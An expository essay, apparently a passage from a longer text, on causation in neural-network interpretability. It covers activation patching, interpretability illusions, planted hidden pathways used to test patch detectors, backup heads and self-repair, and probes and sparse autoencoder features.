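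We could also count only the simplest way of carrying out an intervention. In a study of smoking, this would exclude participants who took up running to make up for the cigarettes. But whether a model's predictions are correct then depends on what we consider simple. Jørgensen and colleagues imagine a person choosing among six places, three on the left and three on the right. Two of the left ones give a reward, so a model predicts that going left will succeed two thirds of the time. This is correct if the simplest way to go left is to pick one of the three places at random, but wrong if it is to walk to the nearest place, which has no reward.

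### Starting from actions

Janzing and Garrido Mejia avoid the circularity by taking a set of elementary actions as given. X causes Y relative to that set if the set contains only two kinds of action: those that change X but preserve the relation between X and Y, and those that preserve X but change the relation.

In one example, a person can transfer money between a savings account and a current account, and pay money into or out of the current account. Transfers change both balances but preserve their sum. Payments change the current balance and the sum but not the savings balance. Relative to these actions, the savings balance causes the current balance. If the person's salary and all other payments went into the savings account instead, the causal direction would reverse.

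The direction of causation thus depends partly on which actions count as elementary, and Janzing and Garrido Mejia admit that people may disagree about that. In the small network, where h = x1 + x2 and y = 2h + 3x2, their account at least agrees with the program. If the elementary actions are overwriting h and overwriting y, then h causes y, because overwriting h changes y but preserves the relation between them, whereas overwriting y changes the relation but leaves h unchanged.

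They also consider hardware analysis, which means opening up a device and following its wires. They doubt that this helps in a field like economics, where finding out which variable an action affects directly may be no easier than finding out how the variables affect one another. In a neural network, the direct effect is easy to identify because the code shows which activation an edit sets, whatever happens to the output. A researcher therefore can't explain away a failed prediction as Sofia did.

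This advantage disappears for variables that have no fixed place in the code. Jørgensen and colleagues give the example of making a language model more honest. A company could train it on human ratings or on a written set of principles, and people have no shared intuition about whether these are the same intervention.

### Checking an activation edit

When a researcher overwrites h in the small network, the program guarantees Woodward's first three conditions. The edit changes h, h no longer depends on the inputs, and the edit affects y only through h.

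Many experiments instead add something to an activation, such as the average difference between its values for plural and singular subjects. The activation then still depends on the prompt, so the edit fails the second condition. This matters little in a network, because the researcher can run the same prompt with and without the addition and compare the outputs.

Whether an intervention meets the fourth condition depends on how the researcher chooses the new values. Suppose each new value of h comes from a second prompt with the same x2 as the first but a different, independent x1. Researchers often match prompts this closely so that only one thing differs. But because the prompts share x2, the new value of h is correlated with x2, which also affects y through the bypass path. If the researcher fits a line to the new values of h and the resulting values of y, the slope is 3.5, as it was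 without any intervention. If the second prompt is independent of the first, the slope is 2.

Comparing each patched run with the unpatched run on the same prompt also gives the right answer, because the term 3x2 is the same in both and cancels. Most patching studies make this comparison.

An edit can therefore meet every condition and also satisfy modularity, since the program applies the same equations before and after the edit. But those equations may include computation that ordinary inputs never trigger, so an edit outside the natural range can reveal a real causal relation that plays no part in what the network normally does. Suppose y = max(0, h − 10) and h never exceeds 3 on ordinary inputs. Setting h to 12 raises y from 0 to 2, so h is a cause of y by Woodward's definition, but h makes no difference to y on ordinary inputs, where y is always 0.

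### A patch that succeeds through a dormant path

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023), Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described how this can mislead researchers who patch a subspace. Patching a subspace means replacing some combination of activations, such as the sum of two units, while leaving other combinations unchanged. A network with one input x and three hidden units shows the problem:

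h1 = x

h2 = 0

h3 = x

y = 2h2 + h3

The output always equals x, and only unit h3 passes x to the output. Unit h1 varies with the input but isn't connected to the output. Unit h2 is connected to the output but is dormant, meaning it doesn't vary with the input.

Suppose a researcher runs the network with x = 1 and patches in the sum h1 + h2 from a run with x = 5, leaving the difference h1 − h2 and the unit h3 unchanged. The sum is now 5 and the difference is still 1, so h1 becomes 3 and h2 becomes 2. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it would be if the sum carried x to the output.

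The patch works perfectly, but it does so by switching on a unit that is never active in ordinary runs. Patching h1 or h2 alone would have had no effect. Makelov et al. called this an interpretability illusion and reported examples from real language models choosing the right name and recalling facts.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, who had helped develop DAS, published a reply in 2024. They argued that the technical definition of an illusion is too broad, because explanations that most people would consider good can also meet it. They attributed the illusions found in real models to how Makelov and his co-authors had trained and evaluated their patches.

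The definition of a misleading patch needs care, as its critics argued. We can split almost any direction in a network's activations into a part that the next layer reads and a part that it ignores, so finding an ignored part doesn't prove that a patch is misleading. But in the three-unit network, a patch can give a perfect result through a path the network otherwise never uses. The dispute is mainly about how often this happens in practice, which neither the example nor the objection to the definition can settle.

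### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Common intervention methods move activations outside their natural range. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple geometric reason. Suppose the natural values of two units fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge. Combining the first unit's value from (1, 0) with the second unit's value from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from the centre. Some combination of this kind will fall outside the natural range unless that range is a box whose sides line up with the units' axes.

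In three kinds of experiment on language models, the edited activations were further from natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other. The experiments added an average difference to activations, swapped activations using distributed alignment search (DAS), or replaced activations with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder (a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features).

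Setting a unit outside its natural range isn't always a problem. In the three-unit network, setting h1 to 1,000 has no effect on the output, because nothing downstream uses h1. Grant and colleagues call such a divergence harmless. They call a divergence pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, which is a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after the edit.

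They built a small example in which four activations, a, b, c and d, feed three units:

unit 1 = max(0, 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)

unit 2 = max(0, b − 0.5)

unit 3 = max(0, a + b − c − d)

The network adds up the three units and answers "class A" if the total is above 0. There are two natural inputs of each class. The experimenter adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each class B input.

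| Values of a, b, c and d | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First class A input: 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second class A input: 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| First class B input: 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second class B input: 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First class B input after the edit: 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second class B input after the edit: 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

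The edit changes the answer to "class A" for both class B inputs. For the first, it works entirely through unit 3, which is inactive on all four natural inputs. For the second, it works through unit 1, which also responds to a natural class A input. A researcher who looked only at the answers would count the two edits as equally successful.

Grant and colleagues suggest moving edited activations back to the nearest mixture of natural ones. For the first class B input, that mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which brings the total back to 0. This point is the average of the two class A inputs, but the network doesn't classify it as class A. A mixture of natural activations may itself be unnatural, so a failure after this correction is also hard to interpret.

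A hidden pathway can also have effects that the experiment doesn't test for. In an extended version of the example, the same edit makes the network answer "class A" in some contexts, but in others it produces a third answer, "class C", that the unedited network would not give there. Testing every context isn't feasible.

Whether a divergence is harmful depends on what the researcher claims. A hidden pathway may be acceptable if the claim is only that pushing activations in some direction is enough to control the output, but it undermines the claim that the network itself uses that direction.

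Grant and colleagues partly addressed this problem by training DAS with an added penalty for edited activations that were far from natural ones with the intended properties. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced this divergence without lowering the success rate of the swaps. They acknowledge that hidden pathways may remain even when the divergence is smaller.

### Planting pathways on purpose

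In an ordinary model, nobody knows which patches succeed for the wrong reason. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, a September 2026 preprint, Liu and Chen added hidden pathways to four language models (GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B) to create cases where this is known. They used two tasks: choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a subject, and choosing "he" or "she" after prompts such as "The king from Paris said that".

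Each planted unit reads the input x of an MLP layer later than the one being patched, and computes

planted activation = max(0, u·x − b)

Here u·x measures how far x extends in a chosen direction u. The threshold b is slightly higher than the largest value of u·x on any test prompt, so the unit is always 0 unless an intervention pushes x further along u than any of those prompts does. Liu and Chen planted 24 such units, connected in one of four ways, in each setting they tested.

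They then ran 1,405,500 interventions. For each one, they compared the outputs with the planted units switched on and off. If an intervention produced the intended answer only with the units on, they called it a wrong-mechanism success.

A good detector should give wrong-mechanism successes higher scores than genuine ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. A detector with an AUROC below 0.5 tends to rank the cases the wrong way round.

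The table gives the range of results across the four models for the gender task. "Distance" is measured from the edited activation to the nearest natural one. The other two columns give the results from two versions of a test on later layers.

| What the planted units drive | Distance | Range test | Range test after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output, through new units | 0.21–0.38 | 0.83–0.89 | 0.82–0.88 |
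| One existing unit | 0.25–0.40 | 0.87–0.94 | 0.85–0.91 |
| 64 existing units | 0.31–0.44 | 0.82–0.94 | 0.82–0.93 |
| 128 existing units, each kept within its natural range | 0.25–0.46 | 0.39–0.70 | 0.48–0.85 |

### Why distance failed

Distance from natural activations, an obvious warning sign, did worse than chance at detecting wrong-mechanism successes on the gender task, with an AUROC between 0.21 and 0.46. These successes tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones were. Liu and Chen suggest that the planted pathways let small changes tip the decision, while genuine successes often needed larger ones.

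The comparison also includes only successful interventions, which probably affects the result. An intervention can succeed by moving the activation a long way or by triggering a planted pathway, so a success without a planted pathway is likely to involve a large move. Similarly, in Papineau's example, selecting people by blood pressure made weight and anxiety negatively correlated.

Liu and Chen also included unsuccessful interventions and used distance to look for those where more than half of the margin (the difference between the logits of the two possible answers) came from planted pathways. Distance scored between 0.53 and 0.80 on the same task. It therefore contains some information about hidden pathways, but it is a poor way to check a patch that has worked.

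We also can't reverse the score and treat closeness as the warning sign. On the agreement task, distance had an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.62 in the two Pythia models, so the reversed score would be no better than guessing there.

### Testing the later layers

Liu and Chen's own test asks whether the decision depends on unusual activity after the patch. It first records the range of each later MLP unit on ordinary prompts that lead to the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end. It then repeats the patched run but forces every later unit to stay within its range. The score is

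(margin before restriction − margin after restriction) / typical margin on ordinary prompts

or 0 if the restriction increases the margin. A harmless divergence has a score of 0, because it doesn't affect the later units in the first place.

The test reached an AUROC of at least 0.82 in every model and both tasks when the planted pathway pushed individual units out of their ranges. This is not very impressive, because the test checks for exactly that. For pathways made of new units, the restriction does almost the same thing as switching the units off, and Liu and Chen identified the wrong-mechanism successes by switching those units off. They call these cases sanity checks.

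A pathway is harder to detect when it drives 128 existing units and keeps each within its natural range. Only the combination of values is unusual, so restricting the units one at a time may not detect it. In the three larger models, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70. Liu and Chen tried a version that first projects each layer's activations onto the pattern formed by the 30 most similar natural ones. This raised the AUROC to between 0.73 and 0.85 in both Pythia models and on the agreement task in Qwen. On the gender task, the AUROC was only 0.48 in Qwen and 0.57 in GPT-2, close to guessing.

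### A trained search finds the shortcuts

The danger is greater when a researcher trains a patch to succeed instead of choosing it in advance. DAS adjusts a direction until swapping activations along it changes the answer as intended, and nothing in this training favors the route the network normally uses. On the gender task, when the planted pathways pushed units out of their ranges, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes depended mainly on those pathways. On the agreement task in GPT-2, where the natural signal is strong, the share was at most 7%, but in the larger models it was 17% to 76%.

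Liu and Chen also ran a restricted version of DAS that couldn't use the main directions in which natural activations vary or the direction ordinary DAS had found. It still succeeded in 8% to 26% of cases on the gender task, mostly through planted pathways. So a high success rate was not evidence that the search had found the network's own mechanism.

In GPT-2, adding a penalty for unusual activity in later layers reduced the share of ordinary DAS successes on the gender task that relied mainly on the planted pathways from nearly all to less than 5%. The success rate also fell, from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty didn't fix restricted DAS, whose remaining successes still relied almost entirely on planted pathways.

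### How common is the problem in unmodified models?

Liu and Chen applied the range test to models without planted pathways. They counted a success as suspicious if the restriction removed more than a typical natural margin. For standard patches and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successes were suspicious in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and none were in Qwen.

These low figures rule out only some kinds of hidden pathway. In the models with planted pathways, the same criterion detected between 80% and 94% of wrong-mechanism successes when individual units left their ranges, but at most 2.6% when every unit stayed in range. Unmodified models could therefore contain many pathways that keep every unit in range without the test revealing them. The test also ignores attention heads and covers only the last token position.

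Restricted DAS tests the dispute between Makelov's group and Wu's more directly. In Pythia-6.9B, Liu and Chen barred the search from using either the direction that ordinary DAS had found or the direction in which natural activations vary most. The search still succeeded 2,232 times across three tasks, and none of the successes were suspicious. This fits Wu's view that such a search can succeed because the genuine signal is spread over many directions.

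In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, 49 of 154 successes on the agreement task were suspicious under the same restriction, and 47 of 155 were with four main directions excluded, about 30% each. The suspicious successes all came from patches at the last token position. These patches pushed normally active units beyond their usual ranges, rather than relying on dormant units like h2 in the three-unit network. Liu and Chen call these successes only candidates, because nobody knows the true mechanism in an unmodified model, and because later layers may react to the restriction itself and make the loss look larger than it is.

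## Why can a real cause show no effect when it is removed?

A patch can succeed through a hidden pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Experiments can also miss a real cause, when a researcher removes a component that was producing the output and the output barely changes. Philosophers have studied this problem for decades, using examples about rocks and forest fires.

### The but-for test and how it fails

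The simplest test for a cause is whether the effect would have happened without it. Lawyers call this the but-for test, and the philosopher David Lewis built a theory of causation on it in 1973. Interpretability researchers apply it by ablating a component, which means replacing its output with zeros, its average output, or its output on an unrelated input.

The but-for test fails when an effect has two causes that would each have been enough alone, a situation philosophers call overdetermination. Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, imagine two arsonists who drop matches in different parts of a dry forest. Either match would burn down the whole forest, so removing either arsonist alone would not prevent the fire, and by the but-for test neither caused it.

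The removal test also fails in cases of preemption, where one cause produces the effect before a backup cause can. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so by this test her throw wasn't a cause.

### Halpern and Pearl's repair

Halpern and Pearl repair the test by holding other variables fixed while changing the supposed cause. Their definition covers actual causation, which concerns one particular event, such as one answer to one prompt. C is an actual cause of E if it meets three conditions:

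1. C and E both happened.
2. We can set some other variables to values at which changing C would prevent E. As long as C keeps its actual value, E must still happen under those settings, even if we apply only some of them or return any of the remaining variables to their actual values.
3. C contains nothing superfluous. "Dropping a match and sneezing" isn't a cause of the fire, because dropping the match is enough.

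Two very small networks show how this works. Each has two heads, A and B, with outputs a and b. The input x is 1 if the prompt contains a certain name, and y is 1 if the network outputs that name.

Twin heads: a = x, b = x, y = max(a, b)

Main head and backup: a = x, b = x(1 − a), y = max(a, b)

In one network, duplicate heads, A and B, both write the name, while in the other, head B writes it only if head A hasn't. The table shows y when x is 1.

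| Change to the network | Twin heads | Main head and backup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Remove A | 1 | 1 |
| Remove B | 1 | 1 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 |
| Remove A and hold B at its actual value | 1 | 0 |

Removing the heads, singly or together, gives the same results in both networks. Only the last row tells them apart.

In the network with a backup, head A wrote the name and the network output it, so the first condition holds. If we hold b at its actual value of 0 and change a to 0, y falls to 0. When a is 1, y is 1 whatever the value of b, so the second condition holds too. A is a single variable, so the proposed cause can't be made any smaller, and A therefore counts as a cause.

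Head B wrote nothing in this run, and its readiness to write fails the test for a cause, as Billy's throw does. Let r = x represent that readiness, so that b = r(1 − a). If we set a to 0, y depends on r. But the second condition also lets us return b to its actual value of 0 while a is 0 and r is 1. Then y is 0, so the readiness fails that condition.

Halpern and Pearl count each twin head as a cause, because y depends on a when b is set to 0, and on b when a is set to 0. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) allows other variables to be held only at their actual values. Since both heads are actually 1, neither then qualifies alone. The pair is the cause, and each head is part of it. Halpern considers this an advantage because it distinguishes twin heads from heads that are both needed, as in y = a × b, where each head is a cause by itself.

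The 2015 version also suits network experiments better, because the researcher has already recorded the actual values in an ordinary run. But what counts as a cause still depends on the variables we include. If we left out b and described the second network only by x, a and y, we would have nothing left to hold fixed, and A would no longer count as a cause.

### The backup heads of GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found backup in GPT-2 small while studying indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence with, for example, "Mary" rather than "John". The model's logit for the right name is higher than its logit for the wrong one in 99.3% of such sentences, and 3.56 higher on average.

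Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using a method they called path patching. They replaced a head's output with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, but only along paths that reached the logits without passing through another attention head. Three heads stood out for raising the logit difference. These heads attend mostly to "Mary" and copy whatever they attend to, so the researchers named them name movers. Two other heads, the negative name movers, lower the logit of the name they attend to. Repeating the method further back, the researchers found heads that steer the name movers away from "John", and then heads that detect that "John" has appeared twice.

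To check whether they had missed any copies, they removed all three name movers at once, replacing their outputs with averages over the three-name sentences. The logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated the path patching with the name movers still removed, chose the eight heads that now had the largest direct influence on the output, and called them backup name movers.

Testing one head at a time can miss both name movers and backups. When a researcher removes a name mover, the backups make up for much of the loss, and the name movers are still working when a backup is removed. A head's interaction with the rest of the model lowers the scores of name movers and some backups in the same way.

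The heads called "backups" behave quite differently from one another. In 2026, Vaidyanathan and colleagues remeasured each head's effect with the name movers on and off. Three of the eight backups had almost the same effect either way, so they had been contributing all along. The effects of others changed, as did the effect of one of the negative name movers. In the table, a positive number means the head helps the model choose the right name.

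| Head | Type | Effect with name movers on | Effect with name movers off |
|---|---|---|---|
| L10H2 | Backup | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| L11H2 | Backup | −0.36 | 0.24 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.25 | 0.27 |

L10H7 changed by 1.52, far more than any reported backup head. Much of the model's resilience therefore came from L10H7, which stopped suppressing the correct name, though backup heads also helped by starting to copy that name.

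### Self-repair in larger models

McGrath and colleagues named the compensation in their 7-billion-parameter model the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", to measure each layer's direct and total effects. A layer's direct effect is what it adds to the logit of the model's preferred token, not counting its influence through later layers. Its total effect is how much that logit changes when they replace the layer's output with its output on other prompts and recompute the later layers.

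On most prompts and in most layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than the direct effect, even though removing a layer can also disrupt later ones. When a middle layer was removed, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Part of this response is real backup by later attention layers. The rest comes from MLP layers that lower the preferred token's logit less than before. McGrath and colleagues call this lowering "erasure". If a head adds 1 to a logit and this causes a later layer to subtract 0.7, removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.3, even without any backup.

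Wang and colleagues guessed that backups result from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. But the 7-billion-parameter model had backups despite being trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only explanation. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training may occasionally break a component, which would favour networks that can cope with the loss.

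In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) tested single heads in the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families on up to a million tokens of ordinary text per model. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

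Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on the 2% of tokens where their direct effect was largest. The repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes removing a head that had been raising the correct token's logit made that logit higher.

Some of the repair came from neither heads nor MLP layers. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, a step called layer normalisation. Removing a head often shrinks the stream, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it, then

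change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

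They had first assumed that self-repair was purposeful. After finding the rescaling, they warned that other apparent repairs might also be side effects of putting the network in a state it never normally reaches. The rescaling doesn't explain backup heads, so they suggest that the stream holds a draft answer and many layers add what is still missing. When they gave backup heads the earlier stream that the name movers read, the backups began copying names, as this idea predicts. But heads with more basic jobs, such as finding the previous token, don't seem to have backups, which counts against the idea.

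### How much do researchers miss?

Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that experiments which remove components one at a time systematically miss redundant causes. Backup heads and the Hydra effect are examples of preemption, in which another component takes over when the original cause is removed. Mueller concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination, in which several components are active at once and each is enough to produce the effect, in a large language model. Components with the same effect usually add to one another, he concedes, so removing any one of them has a detectable effect.

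Whether effects add up can depend on what the researcher measures. Suppose that two heads each raise the correct name's logit by 4 relative to the only alternative. The probability of the correct name is 0.9997 with both heads, 0.982 with one, and 0.5 with neither. Removing one head lowers the logit by 4 but barely changes the probability, which saturates near 1, so a researcher who measures only probabilities would conclude that each head hardly matters. Measuring logits doesn't help if the saturation happens inside the network, because later layers then receive only the saturated value.

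Rushing and Nanda are less worried about finding circuits, because a search only has to establish whether a component matters, and the few components that matter far more than the rest would usually still stand out after partial repair. Mueller replies to arguments of this kind that the components a search misses may not be a random sample. If networks encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, experiments will keep missing the components that encode those kinds. The name task supports Mueller's concern, since removing all the name movers had so little effect, but such strong compensation may be unusual on ordinary text.

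### Why a chain of causes can break

Lewis tried to rescue the but-for test by counting A as a cause of C if a chain of dependences linked them. This requires causation to be transitive: if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. Mueller gives a counterexample from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks, and the hiker survives. The boulder made the hiker duck, and ducking saved the hiker's life, but the boulder didn't save it. We can write this as

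duck = boulder

survival = 1 − boulder + duck

With the boulder, both variables on the left are 1. If we keep the boulder but stop the hiker from ducking, survival falls to 0. If we remove the boulder, the hiker doesn't duck and survival is still 1. The boulder's effects on survival through its two routes cancel, as they do in Hesslow's pill example.

A chain can also break without a second route. Suppose a unit m receives input from units a and c, and the output depends on whether m passes a threshold:

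m = a + 4c

y = 1 if m is more than 3, and 0 otherwise

When a and c are both 1, m is 5 and y is 1. Removing a changes m to 4, so a affects m. Setting m to 0 changes y to 0, so m affects y. But removing a leaves y at 1, because the change in m is too small to change y. Showing that a affects m and that m affects y is therefore not enough to show that a affects y.

Mueller cites two conditions from Halpern that together guarantee transitivity. First, for each value B can take, some value of A must produce it. The threshold example violates this condition, because when c is 1, changing a between 0 and 1 can only set m to 4 or 5. Second, B must lie on every path from A to C, which the hiker's ducking does not. Mueller expects most chains of units or heads in a network to fail at least one condition. The whole residual stream can serve as the middle link, but it is too large to explain much.

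Keeping only components that affect the output isn't a good solution either, because it can miss the components they depend on. An earlier study of Pythia-70M, a small language model, looked for the features that make it write "4" after a list numbered 1 to 3. The circuit it found included a feature for continuing sequences, but nothing that fed into that feature. Mueller searched again, measuring effects on that feature instead of the output, and found features earlier in the network for single numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences. The search also found a feature for numbers in citations, which may only reflect the texts used. These results helped explain how the network builds the sequence feature, but each link still needed a separate test to show that it affected the final answer.

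Wang and colleagues included such a test. When they patched the path from an earlier head to the name movers, they measured the final logit difference as well as the change in the name movers.

### What the remedies cost

The least compute-intensive way to find backups is to remove the components already found and search again, as Wang and colleagues did. This needs only one more round of single ablations. It doesn't find twins, because the first round doesn't show that either one matters.

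Injecting activity, as denoising does, can reveal twins because each can produce the output alone. Mueller recommends both removing and injecting activity. However, injection also changes y to 1 for the backup head, so it shows that a head can produce the output, not that it did so in an ordinary run. Injection also misses heads that work only in combination with others.

Removing each possible group of heads in turn would find any redundant set, but the 144 heads in GPT-2 small form about 2 × 10^43 groups. Even the 26 heads in the circuit that Wang and colleagues identified form about 67 million groups.

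They needed such groups to test whether the circuit was complete. A complete circuit should perform about as well as the whole model when the same heads are removed from both. The circuit passed this test when they removed random groups or whole classes of heads. They then built groups greedily, adding one head at a time to make the gap between the circuit and the model as large as possible. Some of these groups produced a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference, so the circuit was missing something important.

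Mueller considers greedy search a reasonable compromise. But if the search starts with the single removal that has the largest effect, it gives no basis for choosing either of two fully redundant components, because removing one alone has no effect. It works better for partial redundancy, where the first removal has at least a small effect.

Holding later components at their recorded values prevents a backup from responding, and it needs only about one extra run per head. It would therefore identify head A in the small network, but not the backup. Rushing and Nanda also suggest holding the divisor in layer normalisation fixed. The network may still be in a state that no prompt produces, because the main head's output is removed while its backup's output stays as it was when the main head was active.

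Holding components fixed can also exaggerate an effect. Halpern discusses a bodyguard who puts an antidote in a victim's coffee, and an assassin who adds poison only because the antidote is there. If we hold the poison fixed, removing the antidote kills the victim, so the antidote counts as a cause of survival. But without the antidote, the assassin would not have added poison, and the victim would have survived anyway. Halpern accepts that every version of the definition gives this counterintuitive answer unless we add a judgement about which situations are normal.

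Erasure works the same way. In the example where a later layer subtracts 0.7, the head has an effect of 1 if we hold that layer fixed and 0.3 if we let it respond. The first number measures what the head writes, and the second measures how much the answer depends on it.

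## Can a concept inside a network be a cause, and can it be changed alone?

When we say a language model writes "are" because the subject is plural, we treat a concept (a property people can name) as a cause inside the network. Grammatical number isn't a part of the program the way an attention head is, so we first have to decide which activations make it up.

### What a probe shows

Researchers usually look for a concept with a probe, a small classifier that they train to predict the concept from the network's activations. For grammatical number, they record a layer's activations on many sentences, label each subject as singular or plural, and train the probe to predict the label. If the probe also does well on new sentences, the activations contain information that predicts number, but the network may not use that information.

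But high accuracy may come from the probe itself, as Davies and Khakzar explain in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024). With enough training data, a flexible probe can memorise almost any labelling. In their extreme example, a language model learns to describe pictures from the output of a fixed image network. We could regard the language model as a probe of the image network, but much of the skill in writing captions clearly belongs to the language model. A linear probe, which only multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the products, can memorise less, but it can miss concepts that the network encodes nonlinearly.

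John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave every word a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The network would not encode random labels, so the probe could succeed only by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang called a probe selective if it did much better on the real task than on this control task. Popular probes of ELMo, an early language model, were not selective. The check also complicated comparisons between layers. Probes identified parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second, but the second-layer probes were much more selective.

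Even a selective probe shows only a correlation. In the three-unit network with the dormant path, a probe could read the input perfectly from h1, although h1 had no connection to the output.

In *Amnesic Probing* (2021), Yanai Elazar and colleagues tested whether a network uses a property by removing it. They trained a linear probe to detect the property, deleted the direction the probe relied on from the activations, and repeated this with new probes until linear probes could no longer find the property. They then ran the rest of BERT, a transformer that fills in missing words, on the edited activations. For comparison, they deleted the same number of random directions. How accurately a probe could read a property did not predict how much removing that property hurt BERT's word predictions.

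### Reading a concept and changing it

A probe's direction may also be the wrong direction to edit. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, cite several studies in which the directions that read a concept differed from the directions that changed it. A network with two units shows how this can happen. Let c be the concept and n an unrelated property of the prompt:

a = c + n

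b = n

y = a + b

The best probe computes a − b, which equals c exactly. Unit b contains no information about the concept, and the probe uses it only to cancel n.

When a change to the prompt raises c by 1, a and y also rise by 1 and b stays the same. Suppose a researcher instead edits the activations along the probe's direction, adding 0.5 to a and subtracting 0.5 from b. The probe's reading again rises by 1, but y doesn't change. The researcher would wrongly conclude that the concept has no effect on the output.

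### Total cholesterol and ambiguous manipulation

Many other edits raise the probe's reading by 1, but their effects on y differ. Adding 1 to a raises y by 1, while subtracting 1 from b lowers y by 1. In 2004, the philosophers Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines called this kind of problem ambiguous manipulation.

Their example was total cholesterol, the sum of LDL and HDL. If the score for heart disease is again 2 × LDL − HDL on average, an extra unit of cholesterol raises the score by 2 if it is LDL and lowers it by 1 if it is HDL. Two trials that raised total cholesterol in these different ways would find different effects, even if both were run correctly. LeRoy's ambiguity arose because different inputs could change the same variable, whereas here the variable itself is a sum of parts with different effects.

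Recorded data can hint that a variable combines separate causes. In Spirtes and Scheines's example, HDL also causes one disease and LDL another. Among people with the same total cholesterol, those with more HDL must have less LDL, so the two diseases will be negatively correlated. This correlation would not appear if total cholesterol as such caused both diseases and nothing else linked them. A researcher could similarly take inputs that give the same probe reading and check whether different outputs of the network still vary together, though such a correlation could also come from a bypass path.

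A concept direction is ambiguous when edits that change a probe's reading by the same amount can change the output by different amounts. Let w be the probe's weights, and let g be the slopes of the output, or how much it rises per unit of each activation. A small edit e to the activations changes the probe's reading by w·e and the output by g·e, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If g is a multiple of w, every edit that raises the reading by 1 has the same effect on the output. Otherwise, the effect can take any value, depending on the edit.

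In the two-unit network, w is (1, −1) and g is (1, 1), so the concept's effect on the output is ambiguous. If the output were y = 3(a − b), g would be (3, −3), and every edit that raised the reading by 1 would raise y by 3. The concept has a definite effect if the later layers depend on the activations only through the combination the probe reads.

A researcher can avoid the ambiguity by specifying the edit, for example "add this list of numbers to the stream after layer 10". The result supports a precise causal claim about that list of numbers. Describing the edit as "making the subject plural" is ambiguous again unless other ways of making it plural have the same effect.

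### Are sparse autoencoder features any less ambiguous?

Researchers often hope to avoid choosing directions themselves by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which finds a set of features for them. The version in *Superposition Without Interference?* by Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) works in two steps:

feature strengths = the 20 largest entries of (E × activations + offset), with all others set to 0

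reconstruction = D × feature strengths + second offset

Training adjusts E, D and the offsets to make the reconstruction close to the original activations. Each column of D is the direction of one feature. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, and they can raise or lower its strength to see what changes.

A feature may not be a basic unit of the network. Miller and colleagues point to evidence that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often find substantially different features. Other researchers have rebuilt SAE features from a smaller set of features. In one case, a feature for "Einstein" split into parts for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Raising "Einstein" through its "Germany" part might have different effects from raising it through its "scientist" part, much as raising HDL cholesterol has different effects from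 raising LDL cholesterol.

One concept can also be spread over many features. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, trained probes that could use only a limited number of SAE features. The probes generally stopped improving at about ten features per concept. "Raising positive sentiment" therefore doesn't specify which features to raise or by how much.

### Causation and constitution

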